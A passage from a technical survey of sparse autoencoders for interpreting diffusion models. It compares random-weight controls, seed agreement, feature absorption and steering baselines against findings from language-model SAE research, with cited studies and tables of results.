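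A high Editing Precision Ratio doesn't prove that an SAE feature is meaningful either, since CASL's edit directions came from separate training with CLIP.

### Networks and dictionaries with random weights

A more general control is to run the same tests on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*), using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the trained models and on three random versions. The first version replaced every weight with a random number of similar size, the second did the same but kept the learned word vectors, and the third was the model before training. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new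 random vector each time a word appeared, so no word had a consistent input.

For each SAE, a language model wrote captions for 100 randomly chosen features. It then used each caption to judge whether the marked words in a passage had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the random networks overlapped with those for the trained one, while the control with random inputs stayed near chance. Reconstruction scores for the random and trained networks were also often similar. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models.

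Random layers can pass on structure that is already in the input. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a sparse set of activations and $D$ contains their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The activations $z$ are unchanged and only the directions differ, so an SAE may still find them. Heap and colleagues show features in random networks that respond to the word "papers" or "trainers". Captions for such features can be accurate because the features are so simple. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words than those in earlier layers, but only in the trained models. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which SAEs extracted much more structure from trained networks than from random ones, so the result depends on the data and the test.

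A U-Net with random weights would probably also pass on colours, edges and textures. A feature that responds to blue at the top of a picture would have consistent top-activating images and overlap well with masks for "sky", even if the network had learned nothing about skies.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their main experiments used the language model Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from a random start. In their summary, these SAEs scored 0.87 for captions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for editing facts in the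 model's answers.

The random SAEs behind these figures were not entirely random. The version with limited movement, which did best at editing, let each decoder direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so a learned component could be 0.6 times as long as the whole direction. With the decoder completely frozen, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.60, and in another SAE design the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Detection scores fell least. In one comparison, the frozen and trained decoders both scored 0.70, where guessing scores 0.50. Training therefore improves SAEs, but an SAE can get a good detection score with entirely random decoder directions.

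Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some far more common than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones. The SAEs at the Stable Diffusion 1.4 bottleneck explained 50 to 57 percent of the variance (with the prompt and $k = 10$), which is therefore weak evidence that they found the network's own features.

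### Agreement between training runs

If a feature is part of the network, a second SAE with different random starting weights should find it again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42 percent of the features were shared, and in a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, 30 percent were.

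A convincing caption doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another run. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of an SAE's features appeared in no other run, and some of these had good captions. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a caption score of 0.865, but the feature matched to it in the second SAE was almost unrelated.

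Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should measure this agreement routinely and can raise it by choosing the right SAE design and settings. Their score is the average similarity after the best pairing:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_m \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\cos(f_i, f'_{m(i)})|$$

Here $f_i$ and $f'_j$ are decoder directions from the two runs, and $m$ matches each feature in one run to a different feature in the other. TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia 160M reached about 0.80. Similarity averaged 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common.

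An average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80 percent of features are shared. If three features have similarities of 0.95 and a fourth has 0.35, the average is 0.80, but 75 percent pass the 0.7 threshold. The agreement was still clearly higher than in Paulo and Belrose's experiment, but Song, Muhamed and colleagues used a dictionary half as large and a different part of the network, and chose their settings to maximise agreement. Paulo and Belrose had also found that agreement is higher between smaller dictionaries.

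Low agreement between training runs doesn't prove that the features are wrong. Song, Muhamed and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on artificial data that had 80 true features. The learned features matched the true ones with a similarity of 0.95, but features from two runs matched each other with a similarity of only 0.77, because each SAE had spare features and used them differently.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the training far more often, with 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5 percent. They also compared several SAE designs.

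| SAE design | Average active features | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |

Together, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise. But each SAE divided that part into different directions. Removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones.

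Gerasimov and colleagues then combined the two controls by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, but the features' captions could still score highly. Measuring agreement between runs therefore revealed a difference between the trained and random models that caption scores could miss.

The problem also occurs in vision models. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) describes four training runs of a TopK SAE on DINOv2, a network that learns to represent images without labels. The runs differed only in their random seed, but the similarity between their dictionaries was about 0.5. The paper proposes restricting each decoder direction to mixtures of real data points, which raised the similarity considerably.

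*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that this improvement comes from the SAEs' starting points and the similarity measure. If two runs start from the same points, their features can match even if training did not lead them to the same answer. The measure can also inflate agreement when all directions share a large component. For example, two directions with a shared component of length 2 and unrelated components of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.8. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead changes how the encoder and decoder learn together, which improved agreement between seeds on Gemma 2 2B.

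### Running these controls on the bottleneck

No published study appears to include either control for an SAE on a diffusion U-Net's bottleneck. *SharedSAE* measures "cross-seed" overlap by changing each image's starting noise while using the same SAE. He and colleagues checked CASL's SAE on a second set of faces by comparing reconstruction and sparsity at several penalty strengths, which doesn't show whether the same features reappear. The cartoon feature has the same number in three Stable Diffusion SAEs, but this isn't independent confirmation if those SAEs shared their starting weights.

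Training a bottleneck SAE for Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes about 20 minutes, so ten runs to check whether the same features return would take less than four hours. Features from different runs would rarely match by chance, because a random direction in 1,280 dimensions has a similarity of only about 0.1 with the nearest of 5,120 others. It is hard to predict from language models how closely the runs would agree. Keeping only 10 or 20 features active should help agreement, but these SAEs also had far less training data, and agreement normally grows with training. High agreement would not show what the features mean, since features for corners and edges would probably also return in every run.

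The random-weight control needs a different design, because a U-Net with random weights can't generate images. Researchers could add noise to finished images, pass them through both a trained and a random U-Net, and train an SAE on each bottleneck. Comparing the two SAEs on how similar each feature's top images are, and how well the features overlap with object masks, would show what training contributes. If the random network also produced features for corners and edges, those features would come from the architecture rather than training.

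A test of the first denoising step could give the trained and random networks the same pure noise, then use features from each to predict the layout of the image that the trained model then generates. The random network's score would measure how much of the IoU of 0.26 comes from the noise, the grid and the usual positions of objects.

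## What carries over from sparse autoencoders on language models, and what does not

Researchers who train SAEs on the U-Net bottleneck took their method from work on language models, including the TopK rule and the auxiliary loss for dead features. Language-model researchers have since found serious weaknesses in the method. Some probably affect any SAE, while others depend on text or on how a language model passes information between layers.

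### From a thousand features to millions

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. They mainly used the residual stream, the activation vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. In their main comparison, the dictionary had twice as many features as this vector has dimensions, or 1,024 for the smaller model. Automatically generated descriptions predicted the activations of these features better than they predicted the activations of single neurons or principal components, although the advantage almost disappeared in the last layer.

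In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They checked whether the same features appeared in two separately trained models. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Close matches were easier to find for features, because each feature had 4,096 candidates and each neuron only 512.

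Researchers quickly scaled up both methods. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a TopK SAE on OpenAI's GPT-4.

| Study | Network | Features in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 1,024 |
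| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer language model | 512 to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | about 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million |
| Tinaz and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 bottleneck | 5,120 |
| Surkov and colleagues | SDXL Turbo, four blocks | 5,120 |

In the largest dictionary, 65 percent of the features were dead at the end of training, leaving about 12 million live ones. Gao and colleagues kept the dead share to 7 percent by using the auxiliary loss and a better encoder initialization.

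GPT-4's SAE learned from 40 billion tokens and each bottleneck SAE for Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 12.8 million vectors, but both had about 2,500 training examples per feature. Gao and colleagues found that the data needed for training to converge grows more slowly than the dictionary, roughly as $n^{0.65}$ for $n$ features. Doubling the dictionary takes only about 57 percent more data, so a small dictionary needs more examples per feature than a large one. If the same rule holds for images, the bottleneck SAEs may be undertrained, and longer training runs would be an easy way to check.

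Bricken and colleagues suggest that each feature in a small dictionary covers roughly what several more specific features would cover in a larger one. If so, a dictionary of 5,120 features may describe the bottleneck correctly but coarsely.

### Tokens and image positions

An SAE on a language model normally encodes one token at a time. The token's activation depends only on that token and the text before it, and the model computes it once. At the bottleneck, the SAE encodes one position on the image grid at one denoising time. This activation can depend on the whole picture, and the network computes a new one at every denoising step. Grid positions also don't follow the boundaries of objects, so one position may contain half a dog and part of a fence, whereas the token "dog" is a whole word.

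Text also makes features easier to label. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that activated only on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as in "let's". A person can read the text that activates this feature and the tokens it makes more likely. With images, researchers usually need a second model to caption the pictures or outline the objects, and its mistakes become mistakes in the labels.

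Some of the difficulty of labelling features carries over from language models. The strongest activations of Claude 3 Sonnet's best-known feature, the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, are nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming the feature after its strongest examples gives false confidence, because most of its activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Names for bottleneck features carry the same risk, although TopK may reduce it by setting many weak activations to zero.

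The route an edit takes through the network differs much more. In a transformer, layer $l$ adds its output $F_l$ to the residual stream:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

If a researcher adds $c f$ to $x_l$ at every token, all later layers receive the edited activations. These layers may counteract the edit, but they have no unedited copy of the stream to work from. In a U-Net, the skip connections carry an unedited copy to the up path in the same pass.

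A nearly unchanged image is also weaker evidence for an SAE at the bottleneck than nearly unchanged text is for one on a language model's residual stream, because the skip connections can supply much of the image whatever the SAE loses. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power. The same SAE scores 98.2 percent on a common but more lenient measure, which compares the damage with the effect of setting the activations to zero. At the bottleneck, even a test like the comparison by computing power would be lenient.

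Classifier-free guidance adds a complication that ordinary text generation doesn't have. Guidance amplifies the difference between the conditional and unconditional passes, so an edit made to both passes isn't amplified. A feature may therefore look weak only because the researcher edited it in both.

### Feature splitting and absorption

A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one may have separate features for poodles, terriers and other breeds. Researchers call this feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues observed it with base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 512 features had one that responded to base64 text. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, which responded mainly to letters, to digits, and to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

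In feature absorption, a general dog feature remains in the dictionary but stops responding to poodles, because the poodle feature also represents what poodles share with other dogs. Let $d$ be the direction all dogs share and $p$ the direction that distinguishes poodles, where $d$ and $p$ are perpendicular unit vectors.

| Image patch | Activation | Active features without absorption | Active features with absorption |
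|---|---|---|---|
| Another dog | $d$ | Dog | Dog |
| Poodle | $d + p$ | Dog and poodle | Poodle, with decoder direction $d + p$ |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations exactly. With absorption, the encoder computes the dog feature from $d - p$, which gives $(d-p)\cdot d = 1$ for another dog and $(d-p)\cdot(d+p) = 0$ for a poodle. A poodle then activates one feature instead of two, which an L1 penalty favours directly. TopK has no L1 penalty, but absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another feature, which can lower the reconstruction error.

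Absorption is easy to miss because the dog feature's top images would all show dogs, and its maps would overlap well with the dogs' outlines. But setting the feature to zero to erase dogs would not remove poodles.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures feature splitting and absorption using features for the first letter of a word. For splitting, it trains a classifier on the best $k$ features and checks whether accuracy jumps when $k$ increases by one. Accuracy rose sharply from one feature to two for words starting with L, which suggests that two features represent that letter together, but it hardly changed for words starting with N. The absorption rate measures how often a letter's main features fail to activate because another feature represents the letter instead. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher rates. The bottleneck SAEs for Stable Diffusion are narrow, which should reduce absorption,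 but keeping only 10 or 20 features active may increase it.

Some results from diffusion models come close to measuring splitting. In CASL's face model, a classifier needed several features to recognise smiles reliably, but the reason is unclear. Each feature might detect a different kind of smile, as in splitting, or a part of every smile, such as the mouth or the cheeks. Checking whether the features activate on different faces or on the same ones would distinguish these explanations.

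Absorption is harder to infer from such results, because a test needs a general concept and labels for the specific cases within it. Pet photographs labeled by breed would suit this test. Researchers could find the bottleneck feature that best detects dogs, list the breeds on which it is inactive, and check whether the decoder direction of a feature for one of those breeds contains the dog direction. They could also run the test on feature 6223 in *SharedSAE*, which responds to cats, dogs and horses, using species labels instead of breed labels.

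### When simpler methods work better

The most influential criticism of SAEs on language models comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of detecting a concept in a text and of steering a model to include it in its answers. It tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from automatic labels for existing SAE features, so each already had a matching feature.

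For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three things: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. The detection measure is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

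| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
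| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Prompting steered more than five times as well as the SAE. Difference in means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it, also did better than the SAE on both tasks. Haas and colleagues used essentially this method at the bottleneck in 2023 to find edit directions for faces.

The table also shows that detection is a poor predictor of steering. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but didn't improve steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. Similarly, in the erasure experiments on U-Nets, suppressing features that located an object well could still ruin the picture.

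In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than probes built on SAE features, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of data. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

SAEBench, a set of tests for language-model SAEs, shows that better reconstruction at a given sparsity doesn't reliably lead to better results on practical tasks, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *D-Scope*. This is a problem when researchers use reconstruction to choose between SAEs. The same caution applies to explained variance, a measure of reconstruction that the bottleneck studies report prominently.

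The criticism about simple baselines applies to diffusion models too. SAE features had no clear overall advantage over steering without an SAE in either RIEBench or the tests by Yeung and colleagues. They did better in the DiffLens comparison, but only against single neurons.

### The defence of SAEs and newer evidence

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the poor result to the labels, because automatic captions often describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation by labelling features differently. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for a feature that was active in posts with the tag and inactive in the others. They discarded features with little influence on the model's output and kept the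 50 best feature-tag pairs on each site.

Steering with these features at several sites scored close to LoRA on AxBench but below prompting. The influence filter contributed little, so features often had the expected effect even if they were chosen mainly for when they activate. SAEs performed similarly whether they had few or many active features.

The reply shows that some SAE features steer well, but not that an SAE can steer towards any concept a user might want, because the procedure keeps only concepts with a convincing feature. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, so the new concepts may be easier. Jørgensen and Hansen see SAEs mainly as a research tool, and describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

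At the bottleneck, too, a failed edit may reflect a bad label. Tinaz and colleagues add a word to a feature's list if the feature overlaps well with an object's mask even once. A stricter rule, closer to that of Jørgensen and Hansen, would also count the dogs that a "dog" feature misses and the other objects that activate it. Repeating the quadrant test with only the best-matching features would show whether better labels allow weaker edits.

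A different problem remains even if every label is right. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, examined whether a feature has the same effect each time. They removed the same feature in many texts and recorded how the model's scores for the next word changed. If $z$ contains the feature activations, $D$ is the decoder and $\phi$ is the rest of the network, the effect of removing feature $j$ is

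$$\Delta_j = \phi\big(D(z - z_j e_j)\big) - \phi\big(D(z)\big)$$

where $e_j$ selects that feature. Both terms use the reconstruction, so the SAE's error doesn't count as an effect of the feature.

Removing a feature always changes the activation at the edited layer along the same decoder direction, but the effects after later layers seldom shared a single direction. The experiments used three SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. Features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, often had effects that varied along a few directions. Features active when the model copied a word or applied a rule had much more scattered effects, which makes sense for copying because the word is different each time.

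This probably applies to diffusion models as well. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao showed that the effect of a small edit depends on the block, the time, the prompt and the image. The test by Hoang and colleagues would also work at the bottleneck. One could remove a feature in many images at the same denoising time and compare how the predicted noise changes. The comparison would have to allow for position and pose, because removing the same "dog" feature changes different pixels when the dog is on the left than when it is on the right.

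### Diffusion language models

Two other kinds of model share some of the U-Net's properties and lack others, which helps to separate the causes of its difficulties.

| Property | Ordinary language model | Diffusion language model | Diffusion transformer | U-Net bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the SAE encodes | Token | Token at one denoising step | Image position at one denoising step | Image position at one denoising step |
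| Text provides the labels | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Usually several passes over the same position | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long skip connections around the edited layer | No | No | No | Yes |

A diffusion language model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained SAEs with about 16,000 features on two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. For comparison, they trained similar SAEs on two ordinary language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

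In a diffusion language model, each token is either hidden or visible during denoising, so researchers trained one SAE on hidden positions and another on visible ones. Image positions can't be divided this way because the noise covers all of them at once. The mixture of image and noise changes gradually, so SAEs for image models have to account for the denoising time in some other way.

To steer the diffusion models, Wang and colleagues added a feature's decoder direction at each of 30 denoising steps. Their score combines the gain in the intended concept with a smaller term for perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is. At layer 27, Dream scored 0.38 with the SAE trained on visible positions, and Qwen scored −0.02. But Qwen scored higher at layer 14, with 0.14 against 0.11 for the better of Dream's two SAEs. The perplexity term is an imperfect measure of quality, because repetitive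 text is predictable.

Repeated edits are a plausible reason for the advantage. The edit can influence the text again at each step, just as edits in Stable Diffusion can build up over 20 steps. But the two kinds of language model also differ in training and in the order in which they generate text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. It does show that denoising doesn't in itself hinder steering with SAE features, so the weak effects at the bottleneck of SDXL Turbo need another explanation.

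Replacing activations with the SAE's reconstruction normally makes a language model worse at predicting text. Surprisingly, in the early layers of the diffusion models, it sometimes made predictions slightly better, particularly with few active features. Perhaps the sparse reconstruction removes variation that interferes with the later layers. Because an SAE can discard part of an activation and still improve the model's score, a good score after replacement doesn't prove that the SAE has captured everything in the activation.

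### Diffusion transformers

*TIDE* applied time-conditioned SAEs to diffusion transformers. *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler design, training TopK SAEs on the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1 Schnell.

The initial SAEs trained on Flux's residual stream explained over 60 percent of the variance, but more than 99 percent of their features were dead, apparently because a few dozen directions contain most of the variance. An SAE can do well on explained variance by reconstructing those directions and ignoring the rest. Rescaling the activations so that all directions varied equally brought the share of dead features below 30 percent.

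Xu and colleagues found an even more extreme case in September 2026. They trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, covering five layers, three SAE designs and five ways of preparing the activations. One SAE explained 99.97 percent of the variance while using 1.5 percent of its features. Only 0.5 percent of the features they sampled from it were active in at least 64 images, the minimum their method requires to work out what a feature represents.

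Dead features seem to be less of a problem for the bottleneck SAEs. Surkov and colleagues found none in SDXL Turbo, although explained variance at the bottleneck was far from perfect. Which activations an SAE encodes may matter as much as the type of network. The Flux and SANA SAEs encode the residual stream, which accumulates the output of many layers, whereas most bottleneck SAEs encode the update from one block. Training one SAE on the whole bottleneck activation and another on the update, then comparing their dead features, would help separate the two effects.

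Labelling remained difficult without a U-Net, which is consistent with the difficulty coming from images. Shabalin and colleagues showed Gemini 2.0 Flash a feature's top images, with the activations painted on them in blue, and had it describe what the images had in common. The model then judged whether single images fitted the description. SAE features scored better than neurons. A second method, which builds its dictionary from recorded activations, scored about as well as the SAE, but its features mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the SAE's represented objects such as hats and faces. The scores didn't reflect this difference, although it matters to anyone who wants to edit an object.

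Edits in Flux also had limits. A feature for anime style changed the image when the prompt was "A cartoon" but not when it was "A person". Editing every step caused visible artefacts, so the examples use edits to only the first five of seven steps. Subtracting features removed only small details. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature has little effect if it doesn't fit the image that earlier layers have already begun to form. The prompt may also limit edits, since Flux represents it separately and an edit to the image activations leaves it unchanged. Tinaz and colleagues had expected diffusion transformers to avoid the leakage of unedited information that occurs in U-Nets. These results suggest that factors other than skip connections can also limit an edit.

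Xu and colleagues had more success with local changes. Their method finds a feature from a short text, without captions. It represents each feature by a weighted average of the image patches that activate it most, using SigLIP 2, a model that gives matching images and texts similar vectors. To make a dress red, it takes the difference

$$r = t(\text{red dress}) - t(\text{dress})$$

where $t$ is the vector for a text, and selects the feature whose average is most similar to $r$. The subtraction removes the part that means "dress" and so favours features for the colour. It follows the same idea as the text differences in Asyrp's training. The edit then adds the feature's decoder direction inside the outline of the dress at every denoising step.

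The benchmark has 1,000 cases with changes to colour, material, pattern and similar properties. The next table compares three approaches: rewriting the prompt, adding the difference in activations between the original image and one generated from the rewritten prompt, and adding the best SAE's feature. Gain is the increase in similarity between the area inside the outline and the requested text, multiplied by 1,000. Side effect is the LPIPS distance outside the outline.

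| Model | New prompt: gain | New prompt: side effect | Activation difference: gain | Activation difference: side effect | SAE feature: gain | SAE feature: side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 37.9 | 0.393 | 38.8 | 0.147 | 33.4 | 0.166 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 36.4 | 0.290 | 29.0 | 0.060 | 22.6 | 0.054 |
| SANA | 39.3 | 0.421 | 34.8 | 0.219 | 30.0 | 0.242 |

A single feature achieved 78 to 86 percent of the gain from the activation difference, without needing a second image. The edits on SANA, the multi-step model from which SANA-Sprint was distilled, reused the SAEs trained on SANA-Sprint. This supports the finding by Surkov and colleagues that features learned from one-step generation can work over many steps.

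The gains are somewhat inflated because Xu and colleagues tried several strengths in each case and kept the one with the highest gain. Even a random direction would probably show some gain under this rule. But the choice of feature clearly mattered. With the same SAEs and the same rule for choosing the strength, the average gain on SANA-Sprint was 30.6 when the method used the subtraction and 21.8 when it searched for the full text.

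These results change how the criticism from AxBench applies to images. In AxBench, prompting was by far the best way to steer a language model. For a local change to an image, prompting still gave the largest or nearly the largest gain, but it also changed the rest of the picture much more, so an edit inside an outline can have an advantage. Most of that advantage seems to come from the outline rather than the SAE, because the activation difference gave a larger gain than the SAE in all three models and smaller side effects in two. The SAE does let users find a direction from a few words and inspect the images behind it.

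Xu and colleagues also made the strength of their edits easy to interpret by measuring it relative to the typical length of an activation at the same layer and step. In one example, raising the strength from 0.15 to 0.30 brought no further gain and nearly doubled the side effects. The layout edits in Stable Diffusion 1.4 used a nominal strength of 4,000 on a different scale, so the published figures don't show how much larger those edits were.

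The two tasks also differ, because recolouring a dress doesn't change the layout. Running the quadrant test on a diffusion transformer, with strengths on this relative scale, would make the comparison fair. If moderate edits could place objects in the transformer but not at the U-Net bottleneck, the skip connections would be the likely reason. If both models needed very strong edits, the cause would more likely be the starting noise, the prompt or the features themselves.
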